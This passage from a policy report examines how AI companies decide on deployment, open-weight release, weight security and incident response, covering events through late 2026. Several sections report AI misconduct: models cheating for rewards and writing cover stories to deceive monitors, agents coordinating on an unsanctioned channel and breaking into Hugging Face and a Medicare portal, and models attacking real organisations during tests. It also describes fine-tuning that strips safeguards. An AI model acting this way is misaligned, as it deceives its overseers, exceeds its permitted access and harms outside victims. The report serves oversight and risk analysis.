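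The group has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI gives no number for this. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless further measures bring the risk down. The framework defines a disaster in exact numbers of deaths and dollars, but it doesn't specify how likely such a disaster would have to be for OpenAI to hold a model back.

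OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. This part of the decision requires ML expertise, because someone who doesn't know how models change after release could easily leave out the most important conditions, such as improvements in supporting software that let the same model do much more.

OpenAI's rules for these decisions are changing. In its May governance framework, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August the company was preparing a new version and acknowledged that the original, written largely in December 2023, was obsolete for models that can hack on their own. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the rules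 before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting them eleven days after it said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

### Anthropic's rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version in effect from July 8) centres on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. The company's specialists draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. They report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to choose some of the company's directors.

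Each report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. This is the first committee's standard, which weighs risks against benefits without setting a fixed limit on risk. Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when the current series of versions began, because if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

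That reasoning leads to the marginal risk argument that a company's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. If five companies each contribute 0.2 percentage points of a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, each can truthfully say that four-fifths of the danger would remain if it stopped. But if all five release their models for that reason, the chance stays at 1%.

The argument from marginal risk combines a technical claim with a moral one. ML experts can test whether a rival's model is as capable and as poorly protected as the company believes, but they have no special authority on whether a rival's recklessness is a good excuse. Anthropic therefore requires explicit approval from the board and the trust when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision. In those cases, the report must also compare the company with its competitors and describe what it has done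 to warn the public and encourage regulation.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without them. But it must judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's rule instead changes who must agree to the decision. OpenAI's conditions may be weaker than they look when several companies are competing, because each could stay slightly safer than the least safe one while the general standard falls.

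Anthropic also makes a stricter promise for when it is clearly ahead. If it has a model that can automate AI research and no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Its caution would therefore depend partly on an estimate of how far behind its rivals are. ML researchers can help make that estimate, but the company has an obvious incentive to underestimate its lead.

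### How older industries set a number

Nuclear regulators separate choosing a limit from calculating whether a plant meets it. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the goal allows an added risk of about 5 in 10 million a year.

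Nobody can observe a risk that small at a single plant, so regulators also use intermediate targets, such as damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers work through the ways that damage could occur. If a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and all its backup generators then fail one time in 1,000, the combination occurs once in 20,000 years. If it always damages the core, this one path accounts for half the allowed frequency. Engineers can check every step of that calculation, but the commissioners could not have derived the 0.1% figure from knowledge of reactors.

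Aircraft designers work to a limit of one in a billion flight hours for any single kind of failure that would destroy the aircraft. Regulators derived this limit from the accident record. Airliners had averaged about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators required new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance among them.

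In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeded 1 in 5,000 a year. Frontier AI companies could copy this limit almost word for word. The operator of a site below the limit must still reduce the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

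That second requirement would create a lot of work for ML experts. According to eWeek, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of models in development adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. ML experts can say how many dangerous actions the monitoring catches and whether a cheaper version would catch as many, but someone else has to decide whether the remaining danger justifies spending another 20%.

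### Whether these methods work for AI

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the French nonprofit SaferAI, also proposes that AI companies start with a limit, stating how much harm they will tolerate and how likely that harm may be. A company then chooses measurable signs of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and measurable signs of protection, such as how long skilled attackers take to defeat the safeguards. For each sign of danger, it decides in advance what level will trigger a requirement for protection and how strong that protection must be. It sets both levels to keep the risk within the stated limit.

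OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules start from what a model can do, and nobody outside the companies can trace the thresholds back to a tolerated amount of harm. Ziosi and colleagues found that frontier AI practice fits poorly with established risk management, and these thresholds are an example.

The main objection is that the older methods need a record of failures. After n comparable releases without a disaster, a company can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a disaster per release is below about 3/n. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 releases, and long before then the models would have changed too much for the releases to be comparable. OpenAI doubts, for a similar reason, that safety cases for AI can be as rigorous as those for aviation, citing the "emergent complexity" that comes with each new level of capability. Anthropic says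 it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

A company can still produce a number by multiplying estimates, but the result may mean very little. In the section on threats, multiplying the best estimates for a biological attack gave a yearly chance of about 1 in 2,400. The chance would be 1 in 380,000 with every factor at the bottom of its range and 1 in 40 with every factor at the top. The truth is unlikely to lie at either extreme, but an executive who saw only the middle figure would be badly misled about how uncertain it is.

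Defenders of the older methods can reply that nuclear engineers also had very few meltdowns to learn from, so they estimated the risk of one from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators. AI companies likewise have records of how long attackers take to defeat a filter and how many planted attacks a monitor catches.

Aviation also has a method for parts with no useful failure rate, such as flight-control software. Engineers do not assign this software a probability of error, because its faults come from design mistakes rather than wear. Regulators instead require more rigorous development and checking for software whose errors would have worse consequences. If AI changes quickly, a company can set each approval to expire sooner.

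The reply is right about having standards, but it overstates how reliably the risk can be calculated. Engineers can specify what flight software should do and check the code against that specification, but nobody can yet check a model's weights this way. Nuclear risk calculations also depend on knowing when two parts could fail for the same reason. A clever model might get past the filter, the monitor and the sandbox together, and the chance of that could be far higher than the product of their separate failure rates.

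Even without a record of past disasters, a company can set its risk limit before it sees the results, name the person who accepts the risk, estimate the risk as a range, and write down what would change its mind. An honest range for the risk of a catastrophe may span several powers of ten. A committee may still be able to use that range if its limit lies well outside it, but if the limit lies inside, the committee would have to admit that it does not know whether the risk is acceptable.

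### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and must publish a summary of their risk assessment when they deploy a new frontier model. They must also report serious incidents by set deadlines and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

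SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk for deployment, so a company could publish lax criteria, follow them and stay within the law. Lawyers decide whether the company has followed its published framework, but they may need an ML expert to tell them whether a test summary is misleading.

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closer to limiting the decision itself. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory defines measurable tiers for each serious risk, explains which it will accept and why, and allows a safety margin. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce them, restrict the model or keep it off the market. The company still writes its own criteria, but European officials can challenge them. The Act also lets the European Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. To meet these duties,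 OpenAI has given the board of its Irish subsidiary oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes.

The size of the safety margin is partly a technical question. The margin should be wider if testers might have missed half of a model's ability than if they could have missed only a tenth, and judging which is more likely takes ML expertise. How much extra protection to require for a given chance of error is a policy question.

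Courts decide liability after the harm has happened. Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every safety law. American courts sometimes judge reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, under which a defendant was negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If a $50 million safeguard would have cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 1,000, it would have prevented an expected $100 million of harm, so leaving it out was negligent. An ML expert would probably have to testify about how much the safeguard would have reduced the chance of disaster.

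Both Amodei and Mowshowitz think liability is necessary but not enough. Mowshowitz argues that even with liability, a company has much less reason than the public to prevent the largest disasters. If a company worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, it can pay at most a tenth of it. After the worst outcomes, victims might not have a working court to go to.

### The doubts and the pause of November 2026

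In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. That is a lot of sources for a news story, but it does not show how common the view was among the companies' thousands of staff.

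The sources made some technical claims that ML experts with access to the models could confirm or refute. They told her that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, that reinforcement learning was making them better at cheating for rewards, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the monitors. The sources disagreed about whether anyone would find a solution. That is a forecast about research, and even experts at the frontier deserve only moderate trust when they make such forecasts.

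Other doubts were about the company rather than the model. Employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, and some thought the executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An ML researcher may be well placed to see this because she attends the meetings, but so is anyone else who attends them. A board would be wrong to dismiss the fear because it came without test results, or to treat it as a technical finding.

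Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would stop most outsiders from misusing them, but it would offer much less protection against a model that works against its developers. Anthropic's policy identifies heavy use inside AI companies as the most likely near-term setting for sabotage, since a model there could influence how its successors are trained and tested. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The choice also affects who benefits, because only the company could use or examine the models' abilities. Technical expertise can settle how much danger remains when a model is kept internal, but not whether a private company should hold that advantage.

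Six days later, Amodei announced three precautions, which some news reports treated as one. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough. It had limited internal use of one model while it strengthened monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It had also delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve alignment and protect the weights from theft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

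| What Anthropic held back | What specialists could establish | What was left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new models | How many harmful requests the classifiers miss, and how much effort it takes to evade them | How many misses are acceptable once the public has access |
| Full internal use of one model | Which dangerous actions the monitoring would catch | How much useful work to give up in the meantime |
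| Training of the next generation | How hard the weights would be to steal, and how well the alignment methods work | Whether the extra safety is worth losing at least six weeks to competitors |

The release pause was the most technical of the three because it began with a measurement. Anthropic found that its classifiers fell short of the standard it believed more capable models require. But the company chose that standard, and a stronger or weaker one could have led to a different decision with the same classifiers. The training delay depended less on any one result. Amodei said no incident had prompted it, and along with the delay, the company decided to move more than 100 additional employees, including senior leaders, from building models to work such as alignment and security. Johnson reported that Amodei also meant the delay to encourage other companies to support a wider slowdown,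 which is a political aim.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise doesn't support the idea that the company could not afford a delay, although one morning's trading cannot show that investors welcomed it.

Amodei said the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." Nobody outside the company can tell what would satisfy it. If Anthropic published the highest miss rate it would accept from its classifiers and how much skilled attack they must withstand, outside ML experts could check in January whether it had met its own standard. People without ML expertise could immediately start debating whether that standard was high enough.

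## Releasing model weights

Anthropic could delay a release and restrict a model already in use because it controlled the computers that held the weights. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up that control permanently. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware, alter it and pass on copies. "Open-weight" is a more accurate name for such models than the common "open-source", because most developers keep the training data and code private.

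A developer that releases a model's weights loses several of the protections available for a hosted model. Filters and monitors are separate programs, so a user who has the weights can run the model without them. Refusals come from the model's training, but a user can undo them by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The developer cannot see when people fine-tune the model or what they ask it, and cannot ban anyone from using it.

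Many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but highly motivated attackers are a concern. A single attacker can remove the safeguards and share the altered model with many other people, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. The framework adds that the largest models need so much hardware and skill to run and alter that the danger from them comes mostly from well-resourced groups.

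### The same flaw in two releases

Three days after releasing an update that made GPT-4o more flattering to users, OpenAI began withdrawing it. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025 and that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Even if OpenAI stopped distributing gpt-oss-120b, it could not remove the copies people already had.

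Suppose two companies release equally capable models, and both models turn out to give dangerous advice about chemicals. The first company hosts its model, and the second publishes the weights. Each day the flaw causes ten accidents among ordinary users, and one person exploits it deliberately. Both companies have a fix after three days. The first company replaces its hosted model, which ends both kinds of harm. The second publishes corrected weights. Enough ordinary users switch to cut accidents to two a day, but the people who want the dangerous advice keep the old weights.

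| Harm in the first year | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 30 | 754 |
| Deliberate misuse | 3 | 365 |
| Total | 33 | 1,119 |

Even if every ordinary user had switched on the third day, the published model would have caused 395 harms, 12 times as many as the hosted one.

The company that publishes its model therefore needs much better evidence before release. If each model has a 5% chance of containing such a flaw, the expected harm is about 1.7 incidents for the hosted model and 56 for the published one. To match the hosted model's expected harm, the publishing company would have to reduce the chance of a flaw to about 0.15%. Judging whether its tests are good enough to justify such a low figure takes ML expertise, though the arithmetic does not.

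Publishing also has some advantages that the example leaves out. Outsiders can examine the weights and may find the flaw sooner, and some will repair it themselves. Withdrawing a hosted model can also hurt customers who depend on it.

### Five smaller questions

The decision to publish weights contains at least five component judgements.

| Component judgement | Who can answer it | What ML expertise adds |
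|---|---|---|
| What could the model do after hostile fine-tuning? | ML testers, with specialists in the threat | Essential, because someone has to train the model to find out |
| Would its protections survive? | ML researchers who did not build them | Essential, because someone has to attack the protections and judge whether a better attack would succeed |
| What does it add to models already available? | Specialists in the threat, with ML testers | Needed to compare the models fairly |
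| Who benefits? | Users, security teams, researchers, economists | Little, except on the uses for ML research |
| What does the law allow? | Lawyers | Little, except on technical definitions |

Suppose a report states that a model refused 97% of harmful requests. If nobody tried to train the refusals away before the test, this figure is almost irrelevant to what a serious attacker could do with the weights, since that attacker would try. An ML tester would ask about this, but a lay reader would not see the problem in the report. A lawyer, for example, could reasonably take the figure as a reason to release the weights, and that mistake could change the decision.

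### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker who knew ML well, could collect specialist data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss as this attacker might, using OpenAI's own training methods.

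The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Afterwards it rarely refused, and its general ability stayed about the same. They also trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology and one in hacking. The biology version had a web browser and expert material, and the hacking version trained on 264 practice challenges.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. Wallace and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had judged below its High threshold. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On outside tests from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, when both could browse the web. It was worse than human experts at finding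 mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The hacking version barely improved, and it could not complete any of five simulated attacks on computer networks unaided. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, problems that have little to do with hacking. This result was reassuring about gpt-oss but less so about later open-weight models, because developers have worked hard to remove these weaknesses.

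A real attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than Wallace and colleagues did, because their training sets were small and their supporting software was simple. But they probably overstated how much gpt-oss would add to what was already available, because they did not give rival open-weight models the same hostile training.

METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang examined the method as outside reviewers. They received an early draft and unpublished details of the training data, and questioned the researchers for an hour. Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) report in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* that the reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. It added training data on laboratory troubleshooting, wrote a new test whose questions could not have leaked, and replaced an outdated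 virology test.

OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations:

- The reviewers wanted every test to let the model produce several attempts and choose the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little gain from repeating the rest.
- They wanted OpenAI to drop one laboratory test from its threshold criteria because it covered real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that this would leave a major gap.
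- They wanted to know how far an open model could fill in for a closed one that refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused these mostly harmless test questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

An executive would need ML expertise to judge whether the three rejected recommendations mattered. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, even after adversarial fine-tuning.

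### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Since fine-tuning can undo refusals, developers have looked for protections that are harder to remove. One is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. OpenAI tried a mild form of this with gpt-oss, filtering out some hazardous text and roughly halving several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction.

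O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested a much stricter filter. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, more than 8% of the total. A milder version used a small language model to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. This filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

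The filtered models did far worse on the dangerous topics and as well as before on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as protections added after training.

This protection is limited. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which many people could afford to rent. Casper and colleagues write that nobody yet knows whether gathering suitable text would be a serious obstacle. The filtered models could also answer dangerous questions when given a document containing the answer. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's processing of harmful topics, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. O'Brien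 and colleagues note that anyone who can find the right document could read it without the model's help.

Follow-up work in 2026 has not settled how well filtering works:

- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively suppressed medical knowledge during training as well as filtering it out. In a model with a billion parameters, undoing this took over 20 times as much fine-tuning data as undoing filtering alone.
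- *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning almost entirely restored what filtering had removed from models of proteins, though this took more computing as the models grew.
- Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and argued that their apparent resistance was largely an artefact, so filtering may offer little or no protection against fine-tuning.

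The language models in these studies are all small. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral published in October 2026, has a trillion parameters, about 145 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Filtering may also work better for biology than for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A board cannot settle a dispute among specialists about whether a protection works, but it can find out that the dispute exists and refuse to publish a dangerous model if that protection is the only safeguard.

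### What a release adds

Even if attackers could remove every protection, publishing a model might make little difference if they already had something as good. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for assessing this marginal risk by comparing an open model with closed models and with older technology such as search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the paper, also argued that safety is not a property of the model.

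*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the method in six steps. For fraud by email, an analyst would:

1. describe who is deceiving whom, and how
2. find out how much of this fraud happens without open models
3. examine existing defences, such as spam filters and bank checks
4. gather evidence of how much more fraud the model would make possible
5. judge how hard it would be to defend against the increase
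6. state the assumptions and uncertainties

ML expertise matters most for measuring what the model makes possible. Police, banks and security firms know more than ML experts about existing fraud and the defences against it.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to the research of the time, they found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added. In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president on communications policy, similarly found that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights. It did not rule out later restrictions, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. Both conclusions were reasonable in 2024, but neither shows that a much more capable model would be safe to publish now.

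Marginal risk also depends on when a company measures it. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. During the work, Chinese companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. According to Agarwal and colleagues, these models were already so capable that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art in dangerous biology. The new releases therefore made gpt-oss look safer to publish, even though they had given attackers more capable models to download.

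Wallace and colleagues warned developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of small advances could take open models to the High or Critical threshold without any single release standing out. A company should also be careful about comparing its model with a closed one, which may not be available to attackers for long because its developer can monitor and withdraw it.

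### The releases of late 2026

Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. The scores below come from Amazon (2026). The first column covers software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company kept out of Ergo's training. The other two cover public tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Model | Weights | Amazon's software tasks | DeepSWE (coding) | Terminal-Bench Science |
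|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | Open | 65.4 | 74.2 | 21.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 58.6 | 77.9 | 35.7 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | 44.3 | 69.5 | 5.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 39.4 | 59.1 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 85.3 | 71.3 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 80.8 | 71.2 | 67.9 |

The DeepSWE results alone suggest that open models have caught up, but the science test shows a large gap. The comparison between open models is just as uncertain. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine public tests that Amazon reported, so Amazon could argue that Ergo adds little to what people can already download. But Ergo beat every other open model on all three of Amazon's unpublished tests. None of these tests measures how much a model would help someone attack a network or make a weapon, so they cannot establish Ergo's marginal risk.

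The developers gave different reasons for their decisions. Amazon gave commercial reasons, saying that customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. Mistral also appealed to customers' wish for control. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reported that the company was marketing the model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

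Mistral released Large 4 in stages, with a hosted preview on 6 October and about three weeks of planned testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before it published the weights (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). A developer can still fix or withdraw a model during such a preview. But Mistral kept training Large 4 throughout, and its score on one test of computer work rose from 28% to 41%. Anyone who tested only the first version examined a noticeably weaker model than the one Mistral published.

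Mistral also reported that Large 4 refused 97% of harmful hacking requests, compared with 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These differences matter for casual misuse, since many people will run the model without modifying it. They matter much less against a determined attacker, because OpenAI was able to reduce gpt-oss's refusals almost to zero in its study.

In a framework they wrote together, Z.AI and Concordia AI recommend that developers become concerned at a lower level of dangerous ability in an open model than in a hosted one, because a hosted model's safeguards and access limits reduce some of the risk. This is sensible, but the framework is general and does not explain why Z.AI considered any particular GLM model safe to release. The developers of Beam, an American open-weight model, did publish a virology score, but only for the questions without images.

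Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. Their paper came out before Ergo and Large 4 were released. An outsider judging any of these releases should ask whether the developer tried to undo the safeguards, how hard it tried, and what the model could do afterward.

The answers matter more than they did in 2025 because developers can no longer assume that an open model is safely below the High threshold. OpenAI could compare gpt-oss with o3, which was below that threshold, but by July 2025 it was already treating another hosted model as High in biology. Ergo now scores higher than GPT-5.5, a much later closed model, on Amazon's software tasks, though skill at software does not prove skill at biology.

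### Who benefits

A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to another company can run an open-weight model on its own computers. Mistral argues for Large 4 that a security team can use it to examine the team's own software without a provider refusing requests that look like attacks. Developers can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. Open weights also prevent a few companies from deciding who may use the technology and for what.

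Releasing weights also helps safety research. Rosati and colleagues could challenge the *Deep Ignorance* findings because O'Brien and colleagues had published their models. Outsiders can rarely test a company's claims about a hosted model as thoroughly. ML researchers are well placed to explain this benefit, but they also gain from it, so a company should not treat their support for release as neutral advice.

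Some of the harms are already occurring. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A flaw in a popular open model can also spread to many products, and each product's developer must decide whether to install the fix. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They may underestimate the risk, because nobody could withdraw a published model that turned out to be working against its users.

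For a model well below any danger threshold, the benefits probably justify publishing the weights. The case is much weaker for a model that might be above one, because hosting it first would mean losing a few months of those benefits, while a mistaken release would be permanent. Deciding how to weigh a hospital's privacy against a small chance of an epidemic does not require machine learning expertise.

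### What the law allows

Lawyers have to determine which duties apply. California's SB 53 counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment, so a large developer that publishes weights must still assess and report catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act exempts openly licensed models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk. If the European Commission ordered a company to withdraw an open-weight model, people would still have the copies they had already downloaded. Tse and colleagues report that the Chinese standards body TC260 recommends clearer rules on disclosing risks and prohibiting certain uses.

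A developer can also set conditions through a licence. Ergo has Amazon's own licence, and Mistral planned one for Large 4. A licence lets a developer sue a company that breaks the terms, but it will not deter an anonymous attacker.

### Keeping unpublished weights secret

A company that decides not to release its weights still has to protect them from theft. A thief gains almost everything a public release would have given them, and the company may not know the weights have been stolen. This is mainly a security problem. The standard guide, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights. The first categories, according to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, are running unauthorised code and using stolen credentials, which security specialists have dealt with for decades.

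The guide defines five security levels by the attackers they should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 2 should stop professional criminals looking for easy targets, and Level 3 should stop organised crime groups and dishonest employees. Level 4 should stop routine operations by states with strong hacking abilities, and Level 5 should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Security and intelligence specialists can judge which attackers a company faces and whether its defences would stop them. Executives then choose how much protection to pay for.

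ML knowledge adds a few useful details. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. If the company limits outgoing data to 100 gigabytes a day, a security engineer might conclude that a theft would take ten days. An ML engineer would know that a thief could often halve the model's size with little loss of the model's ability, so the company might have only five days to notice. She would also know which partly trained copies are nearly as valuable as the finished model.

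ML researchers are more important for protecting know-how than for protecting weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods that make models better, which could help a rival or an attacker build its own model. It identifies 44 ways to steal these methods and proposes another five security levels. The methods are harder to secure than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and someone can reveal part of a method in a short conversation. Security staff need ML researchers to tell them which methods are valuable enough to protect.

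## Responding to incidents

A company that finds that someone has copied its weights, or that its model is inside someone else's computers, has to act before it knows what happened. Security teams have decades of practice at this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012) describes incident response as a cycle of preparing, detecting and analysing, containing and recovering, and learning from the event.

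AI companies have borrowed much of this cycle. *Deployment corrections* (2023) proposed an incident response framework for frontier models, for cases where precautions before deployment fall short. OpenAI keeps an AI Safety Incident Response Plan alongside its plan for ordinary cybersecurity incidents. An alarm can come from automated monitoring, an employee, a customer, a regulator or the press. Staff decide whether the event is an AI safety incident and how severe it is. Response teams then contain it, work out its cause, extent and effects, and fix the cause. The company also checks whether it must report the event.

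A bank can remove a hacker from its network and close the security hole without knowing much about the hacker's background. But an AI company's intruder may be its own model, which it wants to keep training and selling, so it has to find out why the model acted as it did and whether it would do so again.

| Phase | Decision | Time available | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is something abnormal happening? | Minutes, if the model is still running | Security staff, using monitors that ML researchers helped to design |
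| Judge severity | Is the alarm real, and how bad could it get? | Under an hour at first | Security staff for the damage, ML researchers for what it reveals about the model |
| Contain | What should be off? | Seconds to minutes | Whoever is on duty |
| Notify | Who needs to know, and what? | Hours for victims, 1 to 15 days for regulators | Lawyers and security staff |
| Find the cause | Why did the defences fail, and why did the model act? | Weeks or months | Security staff for the defences, ML researchers for the model |
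| Fix | What should change, and did the change work? | Hours for a faulty setting, months for retraining | Security staff for settings, ML researchers for retraining |
| Resume | Does the evidence justify restarting? | No outside deadline, but every day costs money | An accountable executive, with advice from both |

### Three cases from 2026

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

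On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The prime minister initially dated the breach to 18 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), but Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) also puts it in June.

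Anthropic's four incidents all happened during cybersecurity tests. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A faulty set-up connected them to the internet anyway, and they attacked real organisations while trying to complete the exercise.

All these models were in testing or internal use, without the safeguards usually applied to public releases, so a response plan that starts when a model reaches customers would have started too late.

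### Noticing that something is wrong

Most of the victims did not detect the incidents themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two organisations the company had managed to reach had detected the intrusion. Australia's security agencies learned of theirs from OpenAI. The exception was PyPI, a public library of software packages, whose automatic checks removed a malicious package about an hour after Claude Mythos 5 published it. By then, 15 real systems had already run it.

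The developers found most of the intrusions much later, by searching old transcripts. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, after a review of billions of runs. In August, Anthropic found an incident that had happened in January.

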